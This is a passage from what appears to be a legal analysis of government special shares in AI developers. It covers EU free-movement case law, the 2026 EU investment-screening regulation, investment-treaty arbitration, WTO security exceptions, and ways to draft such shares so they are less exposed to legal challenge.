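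This leaves some doubt about a share that a private AI developer creates voluntarily, as Austal did in Australia. The state could argue that it had accepted only rights that any investor might negotiate. That would be less convincing if it had demanded the share in return for a permit or subsidy. The private origins of AI developers could also weaken the state's case, because the Court sympathised in these cases with governments that wanted to keep some influence over companies they had privatised. A member state would be safer designing a share that could pass the whole test.

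### How serious the threat must be

Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of concrete building materials, wanted to buy a quarry that produced gravel, sand and clay. An Irish citizen ultimately owned Xella through companies in Germany, Luxembourg and Bermuda. Hungary's technology minister blocked the purchase under a foreign-investment law, arguing that indirect ownership from Bermuda could endanger supplies to local builders. A Hungarian court had already annulled an earlier veto, partly because it lacked adequate reasons, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023).

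The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023). It held that the supply of gravel, sand and clay to builders is not a fundamental interest of society, unlike the supply of petroleum, telecommunications and energy. It also found that the purchase in this case posed no genuine and sufficiently serious threat. A state therefore has to show both that the interest is fundamental and that the transaction seriously threatens it.

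An AI developer could fall on either side of this line. A model that helps run power stations resembles an energy network, and one that can hack into them is an even clearer security concern. A model that writes advertising copy is closer to the tobacco company. Putting AI on an official list of sensitive technologies can't settle the matter. Ianc, Kemp and colleagues at the law firm Linklaters question whether the long lists in European screening laws meet the Court's strict standard.

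### The 2026 screening law

From January 17, 2028, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require every member state to screen certain foreign investments. These investors will need approval before buying into a company that researches or develops general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", or ones suitable for defence or space. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders bill.

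The regulation also covers purchases by a foreign investor's European subsidiary, which the previous EU regulation did not. Xella had exposed this gap, and Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) calls the change the "Xella fix". The regulation still does not cover purchases by investors whom nobody outside the EU controls.

It does not relax the Court's test. Its preamble requires governments to justify any restriction with reasons such as a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. Investors will have a right to be heard and to go to court. A state may block an investment only in exceptional cases, when conditions on the deal and other legal measures would not be enough.

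But the preamble supports requiring approval in advance. It explains that an investment can give a foreigner irreversible access to critical technology, so intervening afterwards would not work. The same reasoning would help a government explain why it needs to stop a transfer of model weights before it happens, although the Court has not yet applied it to a special share.

The regulation could also affect an American special share. It lists "golden shares" among the signs that a foreign government controls an investor. If OpenAI gave one to the Commerce Department and then tried to buy a European AI developer, the country reviewing the deal might have to notify the Commission and every other member state within 15 days of the filing. A share with only a short list of vetoes would probably not give the government control, but a power to appoint directors would strengthen the case that it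 did.

### Two clauses for a European developer

Suppose the Dutch government holds a special share in an AI developer in Eindhoven. Tests have shown that the developer's best model can shut down a regional power grid. This clause would probably pass:

> The company must notify the Minister 21 days before it gives anyone else a copy of a listed model's weights, or copies them to a site outside the EU. A model is listed if official tests show that it can carry out an attack on essential services described in the published schedule. The Minister may oppose the transfer within those 21 days, but only if it would create a serious risk of such an attack and no condition would reduce that risk enough. The Minister must give written reasons, and anyone affected may challenge them in court. If the Minister does not answer in time, the transfer may go ahead.

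The Court has already accepted security of electricity supply as a legitimate interest, and the tests provide evidence that this model could threaten it. The clause leaves the company free to raise money, sell itself or open an office in Spain. It treats all the company's own data centres within the EU alike, because a Dutch minister would struggle to justify treating a secure site in Spain as more dangerous than one in Rotterdam.

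The waiting period is the clause's weakest point. Belgium told the Court that giving notice did not suspend a transaction, whereas the Dutch developer would have to wait up to 21 days before copying anything. The Court might call this prior approval, but it has said that a state may require prior approval if the criteria are objective and known to companies in advance, everyone affected has a legal remedy, and a less restrictive method would not work. A less restrictive right to object afterwards would do little good here, because the weights would already have left.

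Treating silence as consent makes the clause easier to defend. The government could still make an exception for publishing weights, as long as it applied the same criteria and gave the company quick access to a court.

This clause would probably fail:

> Nobody may acquire more than 10% of the company, and the company may not sell a significant asset or move its headquarters, without the Minister's prior consent. The Minister may refuse consent to protect the national interest.

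The clause repeats the main defect of the Elf-Aquitaine share, since an investor cannot predict what the minister will consider in the national interest. It also covers too much. A Danish pension fund would need permission to buy 11% of the company even if it had no access to the weights, and the developer would need permission to sell an office building. Blocking a headquarters move to Belgium would directly restrict freedom of establishment. Deadlines and court review would not be enough while the grounds remained so vague. A member state that copied US Steel's list of vetoes would have a similar problem, because most of them state no grounds for refusal.

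The first clause doesn't let the minister block a takeover. If a French company with no controller outside the EU offered to buy the developer, the Dutch government would need evidence that the company itself was dangerous to block the sale, such as a record of letting spies steal its technology. The government could add a veto limited to such buyers. If the French company belonged to a group outside the EU, the government could use its screening law instead.

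A defective share could remain in force for years. The Commission first wrote to Belgium about its shares in July 1998, and the Court did not rule until June 2002. An AI developer would probably have replaced its best model several times in that time. But an investor does not have to wait for the Commission, because a national court can ask the Court for a ruling, as the Hungarian court did in Xella's case.

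## Investment treaties, WTO rules and their security exceptions

EU law does little to help an American fund that wants control of a Dutch AI developer, and nothing to help a Singaporean fund with shares in an American one. Either fund might turn to an investment treaty, in which states promise to treat each other's investors properly and let those investors claim compensation. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also protect foreign companies, but only governments can enforce them. Many of these agreements contain a security exception, a clause that lets a state depart from its promises in order to protect its essential security interests. A government defending a special share would almost certainly rely on this exception.

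### What an investor can claim

White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* picks out three treaty protections that foreign AI companies might use:

- **Expropriation.** A state must pay compensation if it seizes an investment or destroys its value. A veto will rarely do this. An investor whose shares fall by 3% still has 97% of the investment.
- **Fair and equitable treatment.** A state must not act in an arbitrary, disproportionate or secretive way. An official who refused consent without giving reasons would be most vulnerable to this claim.
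- **National treatment.** A state must treat foreign investors at least as well as domestic ones in similar circumstances.

The investor normally starts by sending the government a notice of dispute, and the two sides then have some months to negotiate. If they don't settle, a tribunal of three arbitrators hears the case. Each side usually chooses one, and the third presides. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, administers many of these cases.

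Tribunals almost always award money and leave the government's decision in force. An investor who won a case over a special share would therefore be compensated, but the veto would stand. The award may be far less than the investor claimed. The Chinese company Zhongshan Fucheng claimed $1.08 billion from Nigeria and won $55.7 million, about 5%, according to a list of cases kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

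A government could not avoid a claim by arguing that it had acted only as a shareholder. In two cases against India, a state-owned company had cancelled the investors' contract on the government's instructions, and both tribunals held India responsible.

### Devas and the 60% finding

In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to let the Indian start-up Devas use part of the S-band, a range of radio frequencies, to provide internet access by satellite. Antrix cancelled the contract in February 2011 after the cabinet's security committee decided that the country needed the frequencies for the armed forces, but also for railways and other public services.

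Three Mauritian shareholders in Devas brought a claim under India's treaty with Mauritius, which does not limit India's right to take action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". According to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018), the tribunal still found that India had expropriated the investment and treated the shareholders unfairly. A majority decided that India could reasonably reserve up to 60% of the frequencies for security. The security exception did not cover the other 40%, so India had to pay for it.

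Deutsche Telekom, which owned Devas shares through a subsidiary in Singapore, brought its own claim under India's treaty with Germany. That treaty allows restrictions for security only "to the extent necessary". The tribunal read this phrase fairly generously for India. IISD reports that India did not have to prove that there was an emergency or that cancelling the contract was the only option. The tribunal still rejected the security defence completely and found unanimously that India had treated the company unfairly, partly because the government had made the decision so secretively.

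The stricter wording of the German treaty probably explains some of the difference. The rest seems to come from how each tribunal judged the same evidence, which makes such cases hard to predict. In 2020 the tribunals awarded about $111 million to the Mauritian shareholders and $93 million to Deutsche Telekom, before interest.

Collecting the money has been harder. Devas and its investors have pursued Indian assets abroad, while Antrix asked an Indian tribunal in 2021 to wind up Devas (ASIL Insights, 2024). Deutsche Telekom took its award to the Singapore International Commercial Court (2023), which refused to block enforcement.

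A government that vetoed an AI deal for mixed reasons could end up in India's position. Suppose a minister blocks a sale partly to keep model weights from a hostile state and partly to save jobs, and a foreign shareholder loses $2 billion. A tribunal that attributed 60% of the decision to security might award 40% of the loss, or $800 million, while one that followed the Deutsche Telekom tribunal might award the full $2 billion.

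### Two words that change the test

A self-judging security exception leaves it mainly to the state to decide what its security requires. Neither Indian treaty has one, but American agreements often do. The US free trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea, for example, both permit measures that a government "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Because of the word "considers", a tribunal that would otherwise decide whether a veto was necessary can ask at most whether the government genuinely thought it was.

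The Korean agreement goes further. A footnote provides that if a government invokes the exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". In 2024 a tribunal dismissed a claim by American investors against Colombia under an agreement with a similar footnote.

The same protection covers American investors abroad. White & Case reports that American investors in the online retailer Coupang have sent South Korea notices of dispute, alleging that the government treated Coupang's Korean subsidiary more harshly after a data breach than it treated comparable Korean and Chinese companies. South Korea could invoke the same exception, but it would have to argue that its response to a retailer's data breach was a matter of essential security.

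### Huawei v. Sweden

In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred companies bidding for 5G licences from using equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. It also required them to remove Huawei equipment from their older networks by 2025. Huawei began arbitration under the China–Sweden treaty in January 2022. It alleges all three breaches described above and, according to UNCTAD, is claiming 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million).

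The tribunal held its hearing from November 25 to December 5, 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). Two years later it had published no award. The 1982 treaty appears to contain no security exception, so Sweden probably has to show that the ban was fair in the ordinary sense. It might still win, because tribunals can take security into account without a special clause. But the condition named Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, as Huawei pointed out in its request for arbitration, and this made the discrimination claim easier. A rule that set security standards for all suppliers would have been safer.

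An earlier case against Canada is more encouraging for governments. Global Telecom, an Egyptian investor, owned non-voting shares in a Canadian mobile company and wanted to convert them into voting shares, but Canada refused on security grounds. According to White & Case, the tribunal showed "significant deference" to that decision. The case is a closer precedent for a special share than Huawei's, which is about selling equipment, because it concerned control of a company in a sensitive industry.

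### Wingtech and the Netherlands

White & Case reports that Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, sent the Netherlands a notice of dispute under the China–Netherlands treaty after the Dutch government's emergency order of September 2025. The notice is the first step towards a treaty claim, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that Wingtech had begun arbitration.

Wingtech and Nexperia have been suing each other instead. Zhang (2026), in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, reports that Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and others for carrying out or helping to enforce the Dutch restrictions. Nexperia has filed a $2 billion case in Amsterdam, accusing Wingtech and others of breaking internal agreements and building a rival supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).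 In November the Dutch court that had suspended Nexperia's chief executive put new limits on Wingtech's dealings with the company. By then Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value in a year, Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports.

If Wingtech goes to arbitration, it will have to separate the losses caused by the minister's order from those caused by the court. The minister suspended the order after seven weeks, while the court's measures have lasted more than a year. The Netherlands could argue that most of the damage came from an ordinary company-law case brought by Nexperia's own managers.

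Wingtech's lawsuit against Nexperia suggests a different risk, that a foreign shareholder could bring a claim against an AI developer for obeying a government's veto. The government might have to promise to cover the developer's costs.

Twenty-six EU member states have similar treaties with China, according to Gáspár-Szilágyi's *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost*. All of the treaties provide for arbitration, though some cover far fewer kinds of dispute than others, according to the legal opinion *Legal Consequences of a Conflict between European Law and Member States* (2026). The opinion also concludes that ending the treaties would not be an effective way to escape their obligations. Such treaties commonly continue to protect existing investments for ten years or more after termination.

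### Who could sue the United States

Shareholders can bring a claim under an investment treaty only if their home country has one with the state they want to sue. American investors therefore cannot use these treaties to sue their own government. The table lists some of the best-known foreign investors in OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Home state | Investor | Developer | Can it bring a treaty claim against the United States? |
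|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | SoftBank | OpenAI | No |
| United Arab Emirates | MGX | OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | No |
| Canada | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Anthropic | No; the 2020 trade agreement ended this right for new investments |
| Britain | Baillie Gifford | Anthropic | No |
| Singapore | GIC and Temasek | Anthropic | Yes, under the 2004 free trade agreement |
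| South Korea | SK Telecom | Anthropic | Yes, under the 2012 free trade agreement |

SoftBank has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, more than any other foreign investor, but has no investment treaty with the United States to rely on. An investor in this position can sometimes gain protection by holding its shares through a company in a country that has a treaty. MGX could perhaps use a Singaporean subsidiary, but the subsidiary would need real business in Singapore, and MGX would have to move the shares before it could foresee a dispute. Anthropic's listing lets anyone buy its shares, so a fund from Poland, which has an investment treaty with the United States, could in theory bring a claim. But arbitration costs millions of dollars, so small shareholders would seldom find it worthwhile.

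Suppose GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, owns 1% of Anthropic. The company is worth $1.5 trillion, and an American chipmaker offers $2 trillion for it. The Commerce Department uses a special share to veto the sale, which costs GIC a gain of $5 billion.

GIC's claim would be weak even without a security exception. The veto hurt American shareholders just as much, so there was no discrimination. GIC still owns its shares, so there was probably no expropriation. Under American agreements, tribunals judge expropriation by much the same factors as the US Supreme Court used in *Penn Central*. The agreements also require only the minimum standard of fair treatment under customary international law, which many tribunals understand as a ban on serious misconduct.

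The United States could then invoke the security exception. GIC's best reply would be that Commerce had acted in bad faith, for example by offering to approve the sale if Anthropic dropped its ban on domestic surveillance. A tribunal might consider that argument under the Singapore agreement. The same argument would be less likely to help SK Telecom, because of the footnote in the Korean agreement.

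A Singaporean company that wanted to buy Anthropic itself would have a better claim, because a veto aimed at foreign buyers would treat it worse than an American bidder. The agreement protects investors who are trying to invest as well as those who already have, while most older European treaties protect only existing investors. But the security exception would still apply, and a government can most easily argue that it was protecting its security when it has blocked a foreign takeover.

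A European government would face less risk of treaty claims from American investors than from Chinese ones. The United States has no investment treaty with Britain, the Netherlands, France or Germany. If Britain forced Google to accept a special share in DeepMind, Google could not bring a treaty claim as an American company, although it might be able to bring one through a subsidiary in another country.

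### What WTO members have promised

The WTO's services agreement (GATS) could cover a special share because it treats opening or buying a business abroad as a way of supplying services there. Each country lists the industries it has opened to foreigners and any limits it wants to keep. The United States opened computer services almost completely in the 1990s, and running an AI model for paying customers probably counts as a computer service.

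A country that has opened an industry without limits may not cap foreign shareholding in it or treat foreign suppliers worse than its own. A charter that restricted foreigners to 25% of a developer's shares would probably break the rule against caps, and a veto that applied only to foreign buyers could break the rule against worse treatment. A veto over every sale would be much easier to defend, unless the government approved American buyers and refused everyone else.

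Only governments can bring WTO cases, so Singapore would have to act for GIC, and it might prefer not to quarrel with Washington over one investment. If Singapore won, the United States would have to change its rules but would not have to compensate GIC for past losses. If the United States refused, Singapore could get permission to retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs. A threat from the EU would be more serious, because the EU buys far more from the United States.

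### How WTO panels read the security exception

GATS lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only if the action relates to services that supply the armed forces, to nuclear materials, or to a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The WTO's agreements on goods and intellectual property have very similar clauses. The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the whole clause applies, but panels, which act as the WTO's trial courts, disagree.

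In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its exports from crossing Russian territory to reach Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel decided that a government may judge which measures are necessary to protect its security, but that the panel must judge whether there was an emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict or something close to it, such as a crisis or general instability in or around a country, and found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 qualified. The panel also required the measures to be plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia met this test and won the case.

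Saudi Arabia passed only part of this test in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property* (2020). After cutting off relations with Qatar in 2017, it made it hard for beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, to hire Saudi lawyers, and failed to prosecute a pirate channel showing beIN's programmes. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that keeping Saudis from dealing with Qataris was plausibly connected to it. But it could not see how letting the pirates go unpunished protected Saudi security.

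In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in four cases over the tariffs President Trump put on steel and aluminium in 2018. The United States had argued that a worldwide glut of metal was weakening an industry its armed forces needed. The panels found that excess steel production was not grave enough to count as an emergency in international relations, which has to be of the utmost gravity.

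A veto to stop a Chinese company from buying OpenAI during a military crisis over Taiwan would probably pass the emergency test, but a veto to stop a Canadian company would probably fail it, however dangerous the model. If the armed forces used the developer's models, the government might have a better case under the clause on supplying them, though no panel appears to have decided how far that clause extends.

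### The missing appeal body

These rulings matter less than they used to, because the WTO has had no working appeal body since December 2019. The United States blocked new appointments until too few members remained to hear a case. A government that loses can still file an appeal, which keeps the panel's report from becoming binding. The United States did this with the steel rulings in January 2023 and kept its tariffs.

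Singapore could therefore win on every point in a WTO case against an American special share and still get nothing enforceable. European governments are more exposed because the EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves. If China won a case over a Dutch veto, the EU could not avoid the result by appealing to the WTO's empty Appellate Body. The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate against a government that does so, which might make Washington a little more careful.

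### Which triggers carry the most risk

The table ranks the triggers from the most exposed to the least, leaving security exceptions aside.

| Trigger | Claim by an investor | WTO claim by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign takeover | Discrimination, by existing shareholders and sometimes by the bidder | Strong, if the country has opened the industry |
| Any sale of the company | Unfair treatment, if the refusal was arbitrary | Weak, unless only foreigners get refused |
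| Copying weights abroad | Unfair treatment, if the refusal was arbitrary | Weak for electronic copies |
| Moving the headquarters abroad | Weak | Very weak |
| Releasing a model at home | Weak, unless the state singles out a foreign-owned developer | Very weak |

A veto over foreign takeovers ranks first because it openly discriminates against foreign investors. It is also the easiest power to defend on security grounds, so the ranking matters less to a government that can invoke a self-judging security exception.

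Copying weights ranks third partly because the United States has agreed with Canada, Mexico and Japan, outside the WTO, not to restrict electronic transfers of information for business. Weights are information, so a veto on sending them to a data centre in Toronto could breach that commitment unless the security exception applied. However, investors cannot enforce the commitment, and the agreement with Japan has no procedure for settling disputes.

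A veto over releases treats foreign and domestic shareholders alike, so it comes last, but the sums could still be large. If a developer expected a new model to bring in $12 billion a year and a veto delayed it for three months, the company would lose about $3 billion in sales. A Korean investor with 1% of the company could hardly recover any of that without evidence of serious misconduct. But if the state held a special share only in a foreign-owned developer, the owner could make the same complaint as Coupang's investors, that the rule was not applied to local rivals.

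### Drafting to lower the risk

The most useful change is to drop nationality from the conditions that trigger the veto. A veto over any buyer who would get access to the weights would cover a hostile foreign company as well as a careless American one. Officials would still have to apply it evenly, because a tribunal would look at their record of approvals and refusals as well as the text of the provision.

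Security should be the only permitted ground for refusal. India lost part of the protection of its exception because it mixed military needs with civilian ones, and the American tariffs failed partly because they looked like help for an industry. Clauses on salaries and prices like US Steel's would raise the same problem. A clause that made the developer buy American chips would be worse, because the agreements with Singapore and South Korea forbid governments to require foreign investors to buy local goods. The Korean agreement allows a government to ask for research to stay in the country in return for a benefit such as a subsidy, so a clause keeping training runs in the country could be safe if the developer received a benefit in return.

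Giving the investor written reasons and a chance to answer them before a refusal would have helped India contest the finding that it had acted secretively. It would also make bad faith harder to prove under a self-judging clause.

A refusal should also go no further than the risk requires. In the Global Telecom case, Canada let the investor keep its shares and refused only the voting rights. The holder of a special share could let a foreign fund invest in a developer on condition that the fund appoints no directors, has no veto over company decisions and gets no access to the weights. The fund would still share in the profits, so it would have a smaller loss to claim.

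Creating the share before a listing is also safer under an investment treaty, because later investors cannot easily argue that the government upset their expectations. For existing investors, a government could offer to arrange a purchase of their shares at the market price before the veto took effect. That could be expensive at a company as large as Anthropic, but investors who declined would find it harder to claim that the government had forced them to stay invested.
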